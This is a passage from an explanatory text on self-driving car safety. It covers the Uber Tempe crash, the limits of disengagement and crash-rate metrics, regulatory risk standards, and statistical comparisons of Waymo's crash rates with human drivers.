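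| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Begins to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it failed to detect that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to handle pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Uber had deliberately included the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. It expected the driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

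Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

The driver had been streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

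The assumption that the person in the car would catch its errors had been weak for months before the crash. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then switched to one, which let it run more cars, and that person also had to log unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely watched the recordings. When they did check between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. The driver in the crash had covered the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had no disciplinary record.

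Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two people on board. A camera alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds, and nobody spent more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the ADS brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and made the software keep an object's path history after reclassifying it. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

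### Fewer errors, less attention

The NTSB links the driver's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it usually works. It cites research that found this tendency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so the supervisor can become less reliable as the driving policy improves.

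Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the safety driver catches 99% of these errors. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. If engineers reduce the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, the car still crashes once every 100,000 miles.

Even an attentive person needs time to take control. In a simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers at motorway speed took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when prompted in non-emergency conditions. People usually respond faster in an emergency, and trained safety drivers should do better than ordinary ones. Uber required its safety drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. But a safety driver often gets no prompt and first has to notice that the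 car is about to make a mistake. At 45 mph, the car travels 20 metres for every second the driver takes to notice.

A human supervisor therefore works best in conditions like those of the experiments by Kendall and colleagues, which were short, ran at low speed and used a policy that failed often enough to keep the person alert. Testing a nearly finished policy at city speeds has none of these advantages. Two-person crews and cameras that watch the driver can partly compensate, but they cannot give the driver more time when the car has left too little to take over safely.

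### California's permit stages

The NTSB criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused process for approving such tests. California had required permits for years, and on 28 April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted updated autonomous vehicle regulations. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls this the most significant update since driverless testing began in 2018.

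A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to deploy its cars. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The mileage alone proves little, because human drivers have about one police-reported crash every 250,000 miles, and a car with the same rate would probably finish a 50,000-mile phase without such a crash.

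The DMV can also tighten the limits on a company that is already testing by restricting its fleet size and the places, speeds and weather in which it drives, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These restrictions are exploration limits set from outside the company, although they apply to the car's whole operation and not to single actions.

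### Why miles per disengagement mislead

California's earlier rules required companies testing on its roads to report their disengagements and miles driven every year. Journalists and companies often ranked the companies by the ratio of the two. The ratio can be informative when little else changes. Kendall and colleagues used it to compare policies on one road, where random driving covered 7 metres per disengagement and the policy trained on raw images covered 143.

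Almost everything else differs between companies. A motorway has fewer difficult situations per mile than a city centre, so a company can improve its figure by choosing easier roads. Instructions to safety drivers matter just as much. Suppose two companies test identical cars, each of which makes one dangerous error in 10,000 miles. The first company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so 20 times over that distance. The second tells its drivers to wait, and they take over once. The second company appears 20 times better, although its cars are no safer and its drivers leave themselves less time to react.

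The ratio can also improve when the driver is inattentive, because an error that the driver misses does not count as a disengagement. On the trip that ended in the Tempe crash, the ADS disengaged about 19 minutes before the impact, when it prompted the driver to take control. The next disengagement came when the driver began to steer, 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. This measure therefore records no errors during the minutes the driver spent watching television. *Physical AI* notes that, for robots in general, fewer interventions do not necessarily indicate improvement if failures increase.

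Engineers can replay a takeover in simulation without the driver's action to estimate whether the car would have crashed, although the estimate depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves. Counting only the takeovers that prevented a likely crash would be a better measure than counting all of them, but it would still leave out errors that drivers missed and that had no consequences.

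Under the 2026 rules, companies have to report more specific events. Depending on the permit, these include collisions, immobilised vehicles and system failures that affect the driving task, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* also lists hard braking. These events depend less on a safety driver's caution, although a nervous driver can brake hard too. Since July 2026, police officers can also issue a notice when they see a test car appear to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. These notices give the DMV information that the companies do not control.

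### Tesla's customers as supervisors

Far more supervised driving happens outside test programmes than within them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the customer has to keep watching the road. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from level 0 to level 5, and a system that needs constant supervision is level 2 at most. A draft of the California DMV's revised testing rules covered only levels 3 to 5. A company therefore needs a permit to test a level 4 car with a trained employee at the wheel, but not to have customers supervise a level 2 system on the same street.

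Uber's safety drivers became complacent despite at least three weeks of training. Tesla's customers need no training, though the car monitors their attention and warns them if they look away. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both cars were Teslas running Autopilot, an older and more limited system. After the Williston crash, the NTSB urged Tesla and other manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting whether drivers are paying attention.

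Tesla publishes the number of miles its customers drive per crash with the system on and compares it with the US average. Critics reply that the two figures differ in the roads, the age of the cars and the definition of a crash. Even a matched comparison would measure the car and driver together. In the invented example above, one crash every 100,000 miles could come from a policy that erred every 1,000 miles or from one that erred every 10,000. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the system after reports that cars using it had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. Such reports reveal errors that the crash figures can miss, but not how often those errors happen.

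When Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat. The employee could order the car to stop but had no steering wheel or pedals, so was a weaker safeguard than a safety driver. The employee may still have prevented some crashes, so the record of those trips is also not directly comparable with that of cars with no employee on board.

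## What level of risk is acceptable

When a car drives with nobody ready to take over, some of its errors will injure people, and regulators have to decide how many injuries are acceptable. Most proposed standards compare the car with human drivers, but they differ in which drivers they use and whether they consider only the total harm. Others set a fixed limit.

### Less harm than human driving

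Automated driving has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. The term comes from a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says the German car industry has since adopted this as its main test of acceptable safety. The paper's own definition is slightly looser and requires only that the car be no less safe than a human driver.

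How safe a robotaxi appears depends on which human driving it is compared with. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. A robotaxi that stays on safe roads can therefore have a much lower death rate than the average driver even if it drives no better. The human average also includes driving drunk, in snowstorms and in 12-year-old cars.

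A good car can also make up for a bad driving policy. Suppose that over some distance, average cars with human drivers have 100 crashes, while new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 when people drive them and 90 when software does. The automated cars have 10% fewer crashes than average, so the balance is positive, but the software crashes 12.5% more often than people driving the same cars. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

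### A competent and careful driver

The UN's 2026 rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Bennett Jones. Manufacturers must also show that their system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026).

British law uses the same comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall. In June 2026, the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed setting the standard at "equal". That standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

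The rules do not prescribe a way to measure competence and care. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, treats the driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. The UK's 2026 proposal for that guidance, also titled *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, names two approaches. A manufacturer can compare the car with a reference driver, such as a model of how quickly an attentive person brakes. The manufacturer can also test for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

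A car can pass under one of these approaches and fail under another. One car might crash a tenth as often as careful drivers but occasionally drive into floodwater. It would beat the reference driver's crash record but fail a test of behaviour, because a careful person would have stopped. Another might pass every behaviour test and still crash more often than careful people, in situations the tests left out. A careful-driver standard can also be too lenient. If a child runs into the road too late for any person to stop, a car that only matches a careful driver may hit the child, even if better sensors and software could have prevented it.

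The UK Government prefers to test behaviours and has decided against a numerical target. It argues that early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, that crash rates vary between types of road, and that crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car.

People disagree about how safe self-driving vehicles should be. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low, according to the Scottish Law Commission. In a later consultation on the "competent and careful" standard, 56% supported it and 39% opposed it.

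### Two meanings of "unreasonable risk"

EU law defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, left this definition unchanged.

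Whether a risk is acceptable can depend on which services count as "comparable transport services". A driverless minibus might be as safe per passenger as a private car but more dangerous than the bus it replaces, so its risk would be acceptable if the right comparison is the car but unreasonable if it is the bus.

In vehicle recalls and many safety standards, "unreasonable risk" usually refers to a specific defect, such as brakes that fail. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads could become much more dangerous without any single fault that a regulator could order the manufacturer to repair. Under the EU definition, the higher overall risk alone would make the cars unacceptable.

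The UN's guidance may combine the two ideas. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes treating a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one within the ODD. This gives manufacturers factors to analyse but no threshold for unacceptable risk.

### One death in ten million hours

In a footnote to the EU regulation's annex on performance, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing automated driving systems to market. It based the figure on crash data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The figure is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar services.

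The EU figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death in ten million hours, or one every 300 million miles at an average of 30 mph (48 km/h). Koopman and Widen put the rate for all traffic at about one death every 74 million miles in the US and every 192 million in the UK. At 30 mph, the EU figure is about four times stricter than the US average and 1.6 times stricter than the UK average.

A limit of one death every 10 million hours allows one death every 600 million miles at 60 mph, but one every 100 million miles at 10 mph. An hourly limit therefore allows a slower car a higher risk of death over the same journey. If a robotaxi takes twice as long because it keeps hesitating at junctions, its permitted risk for the trip doubles. A limit per mile avoids this problem but does not account for city streets having many more hazards per mile than motorways.

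### No incidents in the whole fleet

Even a tiny hourly risk of death adds up across a large fleet. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), a preview of a talk at the automotive safety conference Safetronic, gives the example of 100,000 cars that each use a driver-assistance system for 1,000 hours, or 100 million hours in total. At the EU's indicative rate, ten people would die. At one death in a billion hours, the chance of at least one death would still be nearly 10%.

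The proposed alternative, "effectively no fleet incidents", requires critical events to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole fleet over the product's lifetime. Fraunhofer argues that this fits the record of mature safety-critical car systems better than the usual rates do. The method counts violations of safety goals, such as "do not brake without a reason", rather than deaths, and weights the violations by how critical they are. In the simplest version, a violation counts as 1 in the most critical class, 0.1 in the next, and so on.

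To keep the chance of a critical event under 1% in the example, the system could cause at most one such event per ten billion hours. A company with only 100 such cars could meet the same target with a system that causes these events 1,000 times as often, so the standard allows small operators more risk per trip.

The standard could also reject cars that save many lives. At 30 mph, human drivers with the average US death rate would be involved in about 40 deaths over those 100 million hours. An automated system that caused four would cut deaths by 90% and still not meet the standard. The standard is easier to defend for a component such as a brake controller, which adds a new way to fail, than for a system that replaces a fallible driver.

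### The argument for deploying slightly safer cars

Kalra and Groves (2017), of the US think tank RAND, made the best-known case for deploying automated cars before they are nearly perfect. Koopman and Widen describe it as having popularised the idea that being 10% safer than human drivers is enough. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. A road death is equally bad whether a person or a computer was driving.
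2. Each mile driven by an automated car replaces a mile driven by a person, which would have been slightly more dangerous.
3. Experience in service helps developers improve their cars faster than testing alone.
4. Crashes in the early years will not do much to delay the later, safer cars.
5. Waiting for much safer cars therefore costs lives.

The case for deploying automated cars early depends more on learning and public trust than on their initial safety advantage. Suppose these cars could take over a tenth of US driving, which accounts for about 4,000 of the country's roughly 40,000 road deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 in ten years. If developers then released a version that was 90% safer, it would save 3,600 lives a year. If early deployment made that version available one year sooner, it would save another 3,200 lives. But if a scandal over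 early crashes kept the safer version off the road for 14 months, 4,200 people would die whom it would have saved, more than the first version would have saved in ten years.

Koopman doubts that statistics can protect that trust, because a picture of one child hit in a crossing would influence people more than any average. The Tempe crash is some evidence for this, since Uber did not resume testing for nine months.

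Early deployment also exposes today's road users to risk for the benefit of later ones. This objection is weak if the cars are safer than human drivers for everyone from the first day. It becomes strong if developers release cars that are more dangerous than human drivers in the hope of improving them, or if the initial safety estimate is wrong.

A young person usually matures, but a fixed driving policy improves only when its developer finds a fault and releases a better version. A new version can also introduce a fault into every car at once. Koopman and Widen warn that events such as a large power cut could cause many cars to fail together, which human drivers are unlikely to do. Waymo retrains its policy on data from its fleet, so it does learn something from cars in service, but that does not establish how much faster this is than learning from simulation and supervised tests.

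Koopman points out that automated driving could make trips cheaper and lead people to travel more. If deaths per mile fall by 10% but total mileage rises by 15%, total deaths rise by 3.5%.

Supporters of early deployment can reply that delay also kills people, even though nobody can identify the victims. Similarly, the UK Government does not demand more than careful and competent driving because it expects that a higher standard would delay the safety benefits. Koopman partly agrees. He says that once cars are no worse than human drivers on average, regulators should not hold them back just to improve that average further. Unlike the supporters, he also requires the cars to meet other conditions.

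### What a falling total can hide

Koopman imagines an extreme case in which all US cars become automated and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. The risk balance is strongly positive, but he expects almost nobody to accept the result.

That example raises three independent objections. One is that risk has moved onto a vulnerable group. In a milder case, passengers who can afford robotaxis face no risk of death, while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall, but people who walk because they cannot afford the ride are worse off. The safety charity RoSPA likewise warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences.

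Another objection concerns negligent manoeuvres. Koopman and Widen imagine that pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but that all the remaining deaths happen because automated cars roll through stop signs. A human driver who killed someone this way could not use years of safe driving as a defence. Koopman also rejects the defence that a crash does not matter if someone else was to blame. If another driver runs a red light and the automated car has time to stop but does not, he wants to count that as an error.

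The remaining objection is about specific, recurring faults, such as crashes at emergency scenes. If the developer could fix such a fault at reasonable cost, a good average safety record is a poor reason to leave it in place.

Koopman therefore proposes that a car must meet all of several minimum conditions, including a positive risk balance, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, defensive driving, and compliance with traffic rules unless there is a good reason to break them. A single score would let good performance on one condition make up for failure on another.

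The main reply is that each condition can keep a life-saving car off the road. In the school-crossing case, banning the cars would bring back 30,000 deaths a year. Some groups will also appear worse off by chance. If a regulator runs 20 independent checks, one for each group, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The trade-off may be uncommon, since Waymo reports fewer injuries to pedestrians and cyclists as well as fewer serious crashes overall.

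These replies are more convincing against an automatic ban than against a requirement to fix the fault. A regulator can require a developer to fix stop-sign violations, or to keep its cars away from schools until it does, without taking the whole fleet off the road.

### Half the injuries, but more injured pedestrians

Consider a city where automated cars replace all human driving and the amount of travel stays the same. The numbers are invented.

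| Injured per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 800 | 280 | −65% |
| Pedestrians | 120 | 180 | +50% |
| Cyclists | 80 | 40 | −50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |

The change passes the test of a positive risk balance if all injuries count equally. It probably also doesn't create unreasonable risk as the EU defines it, because that definition refers to the overall level of risk. But the EU regulation also forbids putting the protection of people inside the car above that of people outside it, so an approval authority could object if the cars protected their passengers by endangering pedestrians.

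Britain's draft principles are less favourable, because they call for avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to a group. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission goes further, saying that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. Under the "competent and careful" standard, the answer depends on how the 180 pedestrians were hurt.

Counting each pedestrian injury double does not solve the problem, because weighted harm still falls from 1,120 to 680. The total would rise only if a pedestrian's injury counted more than nine times as much as anyone else's. A separate limit for pedestrians would detect the rise in pedestrian injuries immediately.

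Many residents both walk and ride, and some of them are safer overall. But someone who only walks faces a 50% higher risk and gets nothing in return. The fairest response may be to find out where the 60 extra injuries happen. If most involve cars turning across crossings, the developer could make the cars slow down there and preserve most of the benefit to everyone else.

### From a limit to a speed

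Engineers have to turn a limit such as "fewer than one death in ten million hours" into rules about speed and distance, because a car cannot follow the limit directly. One way is to set a separate limit for each level of injury, then estimate how often a hazard occurs and how badly it would hurt someone at each speed.

Suppose a car drives past parked vans, and once every 100,000 hours of driving a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². It hits the pedestrian at 38 km/h if it was travelling at 50 km/h, and at 16 km/h if it was travelling at 40 km/h. It stops in time if it was travelling at 37 km/h. The table combines these speeds with invented injury probabilities, and the last row gives invented limits for this one type of hazard.

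| Speed past the vans | Deaths per 100 million hours | Serious injuries | Minor injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 50 | 350 | 600 |
| 40 km/h | 0.5 | 50 | 950 |
| 37 km/h | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | 1 | 10 | 100 |

A limit on deaths alone would allow 40 km/h. The limits on serious and minor injuries rule that speed out, so the car has to slow to about 37 km/h before it can detect whether anyone is behind the vans. Engineers call this precautionary safety. If pedestrians could step out just eight metres ahead of the car, it would have to slow to about 29 km/h to stop in time. On a road where people stepped out 100 times less often, 50 km/h would meet all three limits.

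Such injuries are too rare for a cost budget in training to enforce these limits, so it is more practical to calculate a maximum speed and have a safety filter enforce it. That speed depends on the developer's estimates. If people step out ten times more often than the developer assumed, a speed calculated to only just meet the limits would create ten times the allowed risk.

The EU regulation has simpler rules of this kind. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. In the example, driving at 50 km/h would break that rule because the car slows by only 12 km/h. Driving at 40 km/h would satisfy it despite the minor injuries.

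The rules also distribute risk between people inside and outside the vehicle. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, so the regulation assumes that a shuttle carrying them brakes at only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in. It assumes 6 m/s² for a pedestrian or cyclist, even though braking this hard is more dangerous for the passengers. The 2026 amendment is stricter for automated parking at up to 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that crosses or enters its path.

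### What the public says it would accept

Surveys suggest that many people want automated cars to be clearly safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, in which people could tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance required cars about 100 times as safe.

Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports on a British survey that found a lower threshold for personal use. In December 2024, the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people whether they would use an automated car, depending on how it compared with a competent and careful driver.

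| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Little more than a third of respondents would therefore have been satisfied with the legal standard of "equal". In another DG Cities survey two months later, support for widespread introduction almost doubled when the cars were expected to reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% instead of leaving them unchanged. A modest improvement can persuade many people, although it may not be enough for most.

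People give these answers without an accurate idea of current risk. In the first survey, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people died or suffered serious injuries on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Someone who thinks human driving is safer than it is may demand too much of a machine or see little reason to replace human drivers.

Opinions also change when people learn what a standard means. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The share of those surveyed who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Support grew once participants understood that the standard was higher than average driving. But the organisers had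 presented it as a "golden standard", which may explain part of the increase, and the sample was small and not representative.

Even after discussion, participants disagreed about what "careful and competent" meant. One thought half of all drivers met that description, while others associated it with the best 5%. When shown descriptions of crashes, participants often assumed a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. A car could therefore meet the legal standard and still disappoint people who had agreed to it.

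When asked what evidence they would trust most, 41% of participants chose independent certification or audits, and 19% chose crash and injury data from real use. Many distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

Most of these studies rely on questions about hypothetical cars. Willingness to ride in these cars is also different from willingness to walk or cycle near them. A passenger can decline a robotaxi that seems too dangerous, but a pedestrian on the same street has no such choice.

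## How an error rate is shown from miles driven

The most direct way to show that a car stays below the level of risk a regulator accepts is to count crashes and divide by the miles driven. Minor crashes are common enough that a large fleet can usefully estimate their rate within months, but deaths are so rare that the same fleet may need years.

### Three hundred million miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has a true rate of λ deaths per mile, and the deaths happen independently. The number of deaths in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of no deaths is e^(−λn). At one death per 100 million miles, a fleet has a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, so a record of no deaths over that distance is only weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

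To find an upper limit, statisticians ask how high λ could be before a clean record became implausible, which usually means a chance of 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

With no deaths in n miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate is about 3/n per mile. Showing a rate of at most one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. To show that it meets the EU's indicative limit of one death in ten million hours, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph.

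The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if there is one death, 6.3 if there are two and 7.8 if there are three. A fleet with two deaths would need 630 million miles to support the same claim that 300 million miles would support with no deaths.

The limit applies only to driving like that in the record. Three hundred million miles on dry roads don't show how the car handles ice. The deaths may also not be independent, because a faulty update could cause several on the same day, even after a long clean record.

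### Billions of miles for a modest improvement

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

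This is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also considered a car that really was 20% safer than human drivers. It would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it was safer, which would take the same fleet 500 years.

In 11 billion miles, human drivers would have about 120 deaths and the safer cars about 96. Chance alone would move the second number by about 10 in either direction (its standard deviation is √96), so the gap of 24 is about two and a half standard deviations. In a tenth of the distance, the expected numbers would be 12 and 9.6, and the gap would be smaller than one standard deviation.

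The distance needed depends mostly on the size of the improvement. By the same formula, a car that was 50% safer would need about 1.1 billion miles, and one that was 10% safer would need about 50 billion. So nobody could confirm the 10% improvement in Kalra and Groves's argument from deaths before deploying the cars.

Improvements in less serious events take fewer miles to show. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles to show for injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Waymo's fleet now covers either distance in less than a year. But fewer minor crashes do not guarantee fewer deaths, because a car could be very good at avoiding scraped bumpers and still fail to notice a motorcycle at speed.

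### Making rare crashes common in a test

Developers can also create dangerous situations on purpose. Importance sampling does this while keeping track of how often such situations happen on the road.

Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters. The automated car crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true rate is one crash per million encounters. The test then has three steps:

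1. The simulator makes half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, 5,000 times as many as on the road.
2. The car goes through 20,000 encounters, of which 10,000 are cut-ins, and crashes about 100 times.
3. Because cut-ins were 5,000 times too common, each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. That makes 0.02 crashes in 20,000 encounters, or one in a million.

An ordinary simulation would need 100 million encounters to produce as many crashes, so the test is 5,000 times faster.

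The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed frequency of cut-ins. If real drivers cut in once every 2,000 encounters, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. The test can also miss dangers that its designers did not think of. Suppose the car also crashes in one of every million ordinary encounters, for an unrelated reason. The test includes only 10,000 ordinary encounters, so it has a 99% chance of missing this fault and underestimating the risk by half.

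In adversarial search, software varies the behaviour of other road users until the car crashes, then looks for the smallest or most plausible change that causes a crash. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not give a crash rate unless someone also estimates how often people behave that way. Some of the crashes it finds may also be unavoidable for any driver.

Long drives make importance sampling harder. If the software alters other cars' behaviour at hundreds of moments, it has to multiply hundreds of correction factors, which makes the estimate very noisy. To address this, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to behave normally almost all the time and do something dangerous only when it could matter. Crashes are too rare for ordinary RL to learn this behaviour, so the researchers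 removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, surrounded by virtual traffic. Their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

Speeding up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times would reduce 11 billion miles to between 11 million and 110,000. The method depends on an accurate model of normal human driving and on software that recognises the critical moments. Tests with virtual traffic also provide little evidence of whether the car's sensors would have detected a real vehicle.

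Developers can also test software in more dangerous situations by simulating crashes that have killed people. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused these crashes, so the test could not reveal mistakes that only software would make.

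### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The most thorough independent comparison on real roads comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies had to file with the US road safety regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. They had 977 incidents after removing duplicates, and 736 after excluding those that happened off public roads, without the automation engaged, or without a crash.

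Most of the reported incidents were trivial, because companies had to report almost any contact. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents. Of these, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and 64 of those cars had no human driver. The "maybe" cases count as crashes, which raises Waymo's crash rate.

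The crash rate for human drivers comes from police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. The table shows the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
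| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The total of 64 crashes is partly due to chance. If the true average for this distance were 49.3 crashes, there would be a 2.5% chance of 64 or more. If it were 81.7, there would be a 2.5% chance of 64 or fewer. Dividing these two averages by 49.957 million miles gives a 95% interval of about 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles. Even the upper end is 60% below the human rate, which has almost no random error because it is based on 900,000 crashes.

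The same calculation for Austin gives 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so its two crashes are compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. Austin also had no injury crashes, but over 0.555 million miles that only puts an upper limit of 5.4 per million miles on the injury crash rate, well above the human injury rate of 1.42. San Francisco's interval, 1.0 to 2.3, is only just below the human rate.

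Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently between the cities, but this makes almost no difference to the overall figure. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, compared with 43% of the human miles. Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives about 192 human crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The Waymo was the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 crashes, and Teoh and colleagues judged it to be the main contributor in five and possibly in another five. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is some evidence against the worry that cautious robotaxis surprise the drivers behind them, although its interval just includes no difference. The crash rate was higher than the human figure only for cyclists, by 19%. This was based on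 three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

### Waymo's own comparison

In September 2026, Waymo published figures for its driverless cars in five metropolitan areas through June. They cover 271.3 million miles, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study, and focus on more serious crashes.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
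|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

By Waymo's count, its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65. In Austin, the data now cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The earlier result there was probably due to chance.

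The benchmark is an estimate of how often average human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. Waymo builds it as follows:

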